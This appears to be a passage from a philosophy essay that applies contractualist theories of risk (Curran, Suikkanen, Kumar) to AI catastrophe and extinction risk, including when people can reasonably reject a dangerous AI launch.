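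Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* suggests counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. This fits AI quite well, because people who spent twenty years under a 10% threat of extinction have a complaint about those years even if the dangerous system never harms anyone.

It's also unclear which probability to use. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should discount complaints by objective risk, not by risk that reflects our limited knowledge. A developer's 10% estimate of disaster may only reflect her uncertainty about how her system will behave. If its training has already made it certain to turn on people, the objective risk could be close to 100%, and Mina's complaint would hardly need discounting. But the developer can act only on her estimate.

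### Very small risks

In Curran's main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a country's one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. But it reduces each person's risk of death by only one in two million, an expected gain of about ten minutes of life for someone with 40 years left. Curran argues that anyone who compares complaints individually must choose the patients, whether they judge risks ex ante or ex post.

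Curran thinks this holds even for people who allow some adding up of complaints, such as those who would save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death. They usually count smaller complaints only if they are serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. In Curran's example, a man can save a choking child by crossing a fairly dangerous road. He has to cross despite a tiny risk of death, so a tiny risk isn't relevant to someone else's near-certain death. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, named after a charity that distributes bednets against malaria, also measures each person's claim largely by that person's expected gain, and examines how strong anyone's claim to protection from a global catastrophe can be.

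This helps the dying patient if the danger from AI is very small. If a system would save him and the chance that it kills everyone is one in two million, he can reasonably reject a ban, however many people share the risk. But hardly anyone thinks a person has to accept a 10% chance of death to save a stranger. At that level of risk, Mina's complaint is relevant, and so are the complaints of the billions of others in her position.

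In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran takes seriously the objection that her conclusion is absurd. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city's 10 million residents, and a government can either make the city safe or treat one dying patient elsewhere. Her view apparently requires the government to treat the patient. She replies that governments can defend a whole programme of disaster prevention, because over many volcanoes and floods they can reasonably expect to save somebody. Rules that prevent frequent, limited AI accidents could be justified in the same way. Her reply doesn't help with a one-off risk of extinction, because no programme would spread that risk over many separate events.

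Her conclusion also has limits here, because she assumes that the same number of people will live whatever we do and writes mostly about interventions that can barely change the distant future. If a ban on some kind of AI would reduce the risk to people alive now from 10% to 1%, each of them would have a substantial complaint against lifting the ban.

### Refusers who would gain nothing

Mina and Walter both stood to gain from the launch. Kumar discusses a different kind of person, an Amish farmer whom the Stanford Encyclopedia calls Jeb. Jeb wants none of the benefits of modern life but lives under a flight path, and debris from an aeroplane kills him. He had a complaint even before the accident, because he faced a risk that brought him no benefit. Contractualists can answer that he benefits from a broader principle that lets everyone, including him, pursue their own way of life even if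 this imposes small risks on others.

That answer is reasonable when the risk is tiny but much less so as the risk grows, because a 10% chance of death is a lot to bear for the freedom to farm without machines. Many of those who refuse succession would be in Jeb's position if a company took such a risk to create successors, and so would Walter if the successors brought him no medicine. Under the formula *g* / (*L* + *g*), a person who gains nothing should accept no risk. Bostrom's argument depends on what existing people would gain, so an advocate who wants to risk other people's lives purely for the sake of successors can't use it.

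Offering the refusers compensation wouldn't solve the problem. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation, since each may have had no complaint before the accident. People who judge partly by results can say that the victims still have a claim afterward. If a company's experiment destroyed the refusers' farmland, the company would owe them somewhere else to live, even if the risk had been worth taking. But no company could compensate them for an accident that killed everyone, so a promise of compensation gives them no reason to accept that risk.
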